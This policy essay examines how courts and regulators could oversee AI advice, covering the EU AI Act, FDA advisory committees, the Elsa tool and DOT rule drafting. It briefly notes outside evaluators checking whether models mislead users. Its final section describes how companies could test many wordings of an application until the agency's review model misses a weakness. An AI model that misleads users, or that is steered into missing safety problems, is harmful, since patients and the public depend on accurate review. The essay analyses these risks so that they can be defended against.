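One judge sees too few cases to notice most patterns. If one memo in 200 has a serious fault and a judge reads 40 memos a year, the judge will see a faulty one about once every five years. In a court with 100 such judges, they would together see about 20 a year, which is enough to reveal a pattern, but only if someone collects their reports.

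This supports the argument in *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) that judges should not be solely responsible for overseeing AI, because they may not fully control it. The paper proposes dedicated bodies to build human oversight into a system's design and review its use. Such a body could run the tests, receive fault reports from every court and order old cases rerun, which judges don't have time to do.

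The main objection concerns judicial independence. Popotas points out that a government could influence judges by controlling the training data or design of court software. A related case before the European Union's top court, *Rowicz*, concerns Polish software that assigns cases to judges and is under the executive's control. In March 2026 an advocate general concluded, in a nonbinding opinion to the court, that EU law allows automated random assignment if there are safeguards against arbitrary use and interference. Software that advises on the outcome influences a decision more directly than software that picks the judge, so it seems to need safeguards at least as strong.

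Popotas also asks whether judges should choose their own AI tools or all use one verified platform. With a single platform, an oversight body has only one system to test and can require complete logs, but any fault in the platform affects every court. As a compromise, trial judges could use a common platform while the oversight body regularly puts a random sample of their questions to a different model and a human specialist.

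Official approval could also make judges less careful, as it seems to have done with registered experts in the Netherlands. An oversight body could reduce that risk by publishing a tool's error rates for each type of question, not just whether it passed. If judges knew that a tool misreads one contract in 12 but almost never gets a deadline wrong, they would know to check its reading of contracts more carefully.

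### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Popotas reads the Act as also covering case management and court administration, but the Act's preamble excludes purely administrative tasks that do not affect how courts decide individual cases, such as removing names from judgments.

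The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, and design it to record events automatically and let people oversee it. A supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must correct, disable or withdraw it and inform the organizations that use it. A court using the system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system performs and assign trained people to oversee it. The court must also keep any logs under its control for at least six months. Many appeals take longer than that, so a court that wants to rerun old cases should keep its logs longer.

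None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, European courts that want logs or fault warnings from a supplier have to require them in the contract. Even after that date, suppliers will have to warn the court about a fault, but not the people whose cases it may have affected.

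### What outside evaluators may publish

Courts and their suppliers often build on other companies' models, which they cannot examine as closely as the developers can. Two developers have recently given outside evaluators more access.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of the nonprofit METR, with access similar to an employee's | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
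| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto their reports | They publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

The details come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic's strongest protection covers only one organization, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangement covers four organizations, but if a report about a model's tendency to mislead its users came out three months late, judges might rely on that model in the meantime.

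Learned Hand, the tool being tested in Los Angeles, uses models from both companies, so a serious finding by these evaluators could affect it. But the evaluators focus on broader safety risks and are unlikely to discover that a model misreads California's filing deadlines. A court needs its own tests for such errors, and a contract that lets it publish the results without the supplier's permission.

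## Advice to regulators, where no opposing party tests it

When a company asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug, nobody argues the other side. Patients the drug might harm usually don't know about the application, and the company's rivals can't see the company's files. In a lawsuit, each side looks for the other's mistakes, but the FDA has to find the company's mistakes itself, along with any that its own advisors make.

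Regulators are better equipped than most judges to test the advice they get. They employ their own doctors, statisticians and engineers, and they make many similar decisions, so they can learn how often an advisor is wrong. When an agency writes a general rule instead of deciding on one product, it must also publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. A court can review the rule afterwards, but it normally looks only at the record the agency compiled, so advice that never entered that record is hard to challenge.

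### Rules for expert committees

The closest human precedent for an AI advisor to a regulator is the advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses a question in public and often votes on it. ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, an overview from the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, counts about 1,000 of these committees in any given year. Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that the act dates from 1972 and generally covers any committee that the president or an agency sets up or uses, if at least one member is not a federal employee.

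The *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (GSA, 2013) requires a committee's members to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Neither the official who appoints them nor any special interest may inappropriately influence their advice. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), the agency must announce meetings in advance and let anyone interested attend, speak or file a statement, within reasonable limits. The public can also inspect the committee's papers. English shipping assessors worked for more than a century without any of these rules.

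The rules on conflicts of interest are looser for regulators' advisers. The national breast implant panel turned away scientists with any financial relationship to a defendant, but the FDA has often let advisers with financial conflicts serve. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that in the mid-2000s the agency regularly waived a disclosed conflict if the interest seemed too small to affect the member's integrity and the agency's need for the member outweighed the conflict.

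Some ties also escape public notice. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines the lay members who sat alongside the scientists at 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one lay member was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies that year. At about 11% of them, the donors included the company whose drug was under review.

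Members must report such ties to the FDA, but the section for them, headed "Other Involvements", takes up only about 2% of the form. The FDA can issue a waiver for a tie that might make the member look partial. It issues these waivers at 27% of meetings and has never published them. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed any votes. A typical meeting has only two lay members, but they can matter in a close vote.

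### How often the FDA follows its committees

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared the FDA's actions with its drug committees' votes from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the agency had acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. The figures for votes on new drugs depend on when one checks the agency's actions.

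| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approved the drug after a favorable vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| FDA did not approve the drug after an unfavorable vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Overall match | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.

After one year, the FDA looks stricter than its advisors, because 22 of the 30 mismatches were drugs it had not approved despite a favorable vote. By late 2022 it looks more lenient, because 20 of the 25 mismatches were approvals after an unfavorable vote. An earlier analysis of votes from 2008 to 2015, which stopped at one year, found that the FDA went against the advice 22% of the time and was usually stricter than its advisors.

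Much of the change comes from new evidence. Among drugs that won approval, the median time from vote to approval was 700 days after an unfavorable vote, compared with 74 days after a favorable one, and companies may have run further trials during the longer wait. The FDA asked the committee to look again in only eight cases, and the committee voted for approval in all of them, including six drugs it had previously rejected. Many of the approvals after unfavorable votes may therefore not have overruled the committee on the evidence it saw.

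The vote's own influence is harder to estimate. The FDA approved 85% of drugs within a year of a favorable vote and 12% within a year of an unfavorable one. As with the technical notes in Brazil, this 73-point gap is only an upper limit on how often the agency deferred, because the FDA's own reviewers read the same trials and could have reached the same conclusion without the vote. Daval and colleagues also suggest that the FDA might choose committee members who favor the decision it already wants.

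The agency could do that, because it appoints some members for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half of the participating members were temporary. The majority view among temporary members matched the FDA's action in 87.5% of 88 meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence of stacking.

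A public vote at least lets outsiders see when the agency departs from the advice. The FDA's reputation suffered because it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after a nearly unanimous committee vote against it. The agency can avoid that risk by not asking a committee for advice. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. According to a study that Daval and colleagues cite, the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

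### The tobacco companies' challenge

In 2009 Congress told the FDA to set up a twelve-member committee on tobacco, whose tasks included a report on menthol cigarettes. Two tobacco companies sued in February 2011, challenging both the committee's membership and the way it had drafted the menthol report (Leon 2014, *Lorillard Inc v United States Food and Drug Administration*).

The companies objected to three members. All three had testified against tobacco manufacturers and had agreed to do so again, two of them in hundreds of cases, for fees of up to $50,000 or $60,000 a case. They also had financial ties to drug companies that sold products to help smokers quit.

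Judge Richard Leon ruled for the companies in July 2014. He ordered the FDA to appoint a new committee and barred it from using the report, which he called "at a minimum, suspect, and, at worst, untrustworthy" (Cormier and Clissold, 2016, *DC Circuit Vacates District Court Regarding TPSAC*). Public Citizen, a consumer group, had argued earlier in the case that the act does not let a court assess experts' scientific views to decide whether a committee is balanced. If that is right, courts can hardly enforce the balance rule for scientific committees.

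The federal appeals court in Washington threw the case out in January 2016 without deciding whether the members had conflicts. Williams (2016), in *Lorillard, Inc., et al v. U.S. Food and Drug Admin., et al*, wrote for the court that the companies lacked standing because their alleged injuries were not definite enough to sue over. The FDA had not issued a final rule on menthol and might never do so. The agency only had to consider the report, along with public comments and other evidence. If it proposed a harmful rule, the companies could use their comments to challenge the report's science and the members' alleged bias, and then ask a court to review the rule.

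The companies also feared that the members would misuse confidential information or had shaped the report to support their paid testimony. Williams found too little evidence of either. The companies' lawyer had conceded at the hearing that they might have had no claim if the FDA had openly waived the conflicts.

A company can still object once there is a final rule, so the Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief on the companies' side, overstated the effect when it warned that blocking earlier challenges would end meaningful enforcement of the conflict rules in court. But a report can influence an agency for years without leading to a final rule. The tobacco companies spent nearly five years in court and never got a final answer about the three members.

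### AI in agencies' work in late 2026

The FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for all its staff, in June 2025. The next month, three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones (Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*). One source said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." The agency's head of AI acknowledged the problem (The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*). Other staff found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes (Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*).

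Those complaints concern the first version of Elsa. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA has since moved it from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. In May 2026 the agency released Elsa 4.0 and merged more than 40 of its data systems into a platform called HALO. Staff used to upload documents to Elsa themselves, but its connection to HALO lets it search the agency's files directly. The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks this could change how information reaches reviewers. Reviewers knew what Elsa had read when they chose the documents, but if they rely on its search, they may never learn that it missed a report of a side effect.

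The FDA says its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and output, but its announcement gives no error rates. Verification also requires staff, and the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported in November that the agency was still understaffed. Athni adds that reviewers who rely on AI summaries may gradually lose the ability to notice errors in them.

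The FDA reported 148% more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The commissioner and the chief AI officer who promoted Elsa have both left, but the acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Gemini to draft rules and, according to a staff member, had already drafted an unpublished aviation rule with AI. At a demonstration in December, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule but apparently lacked the text that would become law.

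The department's general counsel told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. A former acting AI chief at the department compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

Federal health agencies have also published reports that cite fake studies, according to VICE. A fake study strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone used AI carelessly. It is one of the easier mistakes to catch in a published report, because any reader can look for the study. If Elsa generates a fake study in an internal memo, only the staff can catch it.

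### Which committee rules would work for AI

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers committees with outside members, so it doesn't cover software. An agency that replaces a committee with a model therefore also drops the Act's requirements to hold public meetings, balance the membership and let the public file statements. The agency could adopt some of these rules voluntarily, though some would work better than others.

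Publishing the question along with the answer is the easiest measure to adopt. The FDA's committee minutes already record both the questions and the votes. Daval and colleagues note that the wording varied a lot and may have influenced members. Some committees voted on whether to approve a drug, and others on whether to delay approval until a trial had finished. Models are at least as sensitive to wording as committee members, so the public would need to see what a reviewer had asked Elsa.

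An agency could not publish every exchange with a model, because drug applications contain trade secrets and a rule writer may send hundreds of small requests. A workable limit would be to publish only the exchanges in which the agency relies on the model for a fact, an estimate or a choice between options, with confidential details removed. Requests to shorten a paragraph could stay private.

Public comment may test AI advice even better than it tests advice from committees. If the Transportation Department used a model to estimate how many crashes a new brake would prevent, a truck maker could rerun the model with a different assumption and report how much the estimate changed. But AI may also process the comments, and ProPublica notes that agencies already use it to categorize them. A model sorting 20,000 comments could file an engineer's unusual objection under general complaints about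 cost, where no official would read it. If the agency published the sorted list, the engineer could point out the mistake before the rule became final.

Balance is the hardest requirement to apply to AI advisors. The FDA can see from a split vote that experts disagree, but it gets no such sign from a model's single answer. Consulting several companies' models would only partly solve this, because the models make many of the same errors.

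Agencies should also apply the conflict rules to the AI's supplier. Google's parent company owns Waymo, whose driverless cars the Transportation Department regulates. Finke and Casper found no evidence that Google's models favor Google, but their tests used news stories, not safety rules. With a published waiver, Waymo's competitors would at least know that the department had considered the problem, so the FDA's unpublished waivers are a poor model.

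### Who could challenge AI-assisted regulation

Under *Lorillard*, an objection to an agency's choice of AI model would almost certainly fail if raised before the agency's final decision. The companies in that case could not sue over three named people who had large fees at stake, and a software contract is even less likely to cause a definite injury.

A company harmed by a final rule can sue, but it may not know that AI played any part in the rule. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules, and that readers may not be able to detect it. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, meaning they assume that officials did their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise. Dooling argues that the presumption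 made sense when agencies could be assumed to control the writing of their own rules. Agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, as the Department of Transportation does, but a truck maker could not learn from an entry for a drafting tool which rules the tool had drafted.

Even so, SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former officials expect, or at least see a risk, that courts will overturn some AI-assisted actions. A challenger doesn't always need to prove that AI was involved. For example, a rule that depends on a nonexistent study is open to challenge whoever wrote it. Proof matters more when the rule reads well and the complaint is that no official made the policy choice. To assess that complaint, the court would need the prompts, the model's draft and the officials' changes in the record.

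A drug company has reason to challenge a wrongful refusal, but it will not complain about an approval that rests on an overly favorable summary of its own trial. Patients might complain, but only after they learn about the mistake, perhaps from injuries. If the FDA judged Elsa by complaints, it would hear mostly about errors that hurt companies. It could correct for this by having specialists recheck a random sample of approvals without using Elsa.

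The FDA could also measure Elsa's influence with a randomized trial like the one in Dane County. It could not run the same trial with a committee, because the committee votes in public.

### When companies and regulators use the same model

FDA officials said in June 2026 that more companies were using AI in their submissions, according to RAPS's *DIA*. A company may therefore prepare its application with the same model the agency uses to review it.

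The two could then miss the same problems. Suppose the company's summary has a 10% chance of leaving out a safety problem, and the reviewer has a 10% chance of missing it in the full data. If the errors are independent, both occur 1% of the time. If the company and the reviewer use a model that always makes the same mistake on the same data, both occur 10% of the time. A drug review, unlike a lawsuit, has no opposing party whose expert might still find the problem.

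A company could also test many versions of its application on its own copy of the agency's model, which tobacco companies could not do with the members of the menthol committee. Suppose the model detects a weakness in a trial 95% of the time, depending on how the application describes it. A company that tried 50 independently worded descriptions would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one that led the model to miss the weakness. The company would not have to lie in any of them, and might think of the process as ordinary editing.

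Publishing questions in advance helps committee members and the public, but a company that knows the agency's exact prompt can rehearse against it more effectively. The agency could wait until the company has filed, then publish its prompts while a proposed rule is still open for comment or, for a drug, when it announces the decision.

The FDA could have its model work from the raw trial data instead of the company's description, so that a company would gain less by changing the wording. It could also ask companies which model they used and reread the application with a different one. Neither step replaces a reviewer who knows the field and has time to read the trial, and the FDA has fewer such reviewers than it did two years ago.
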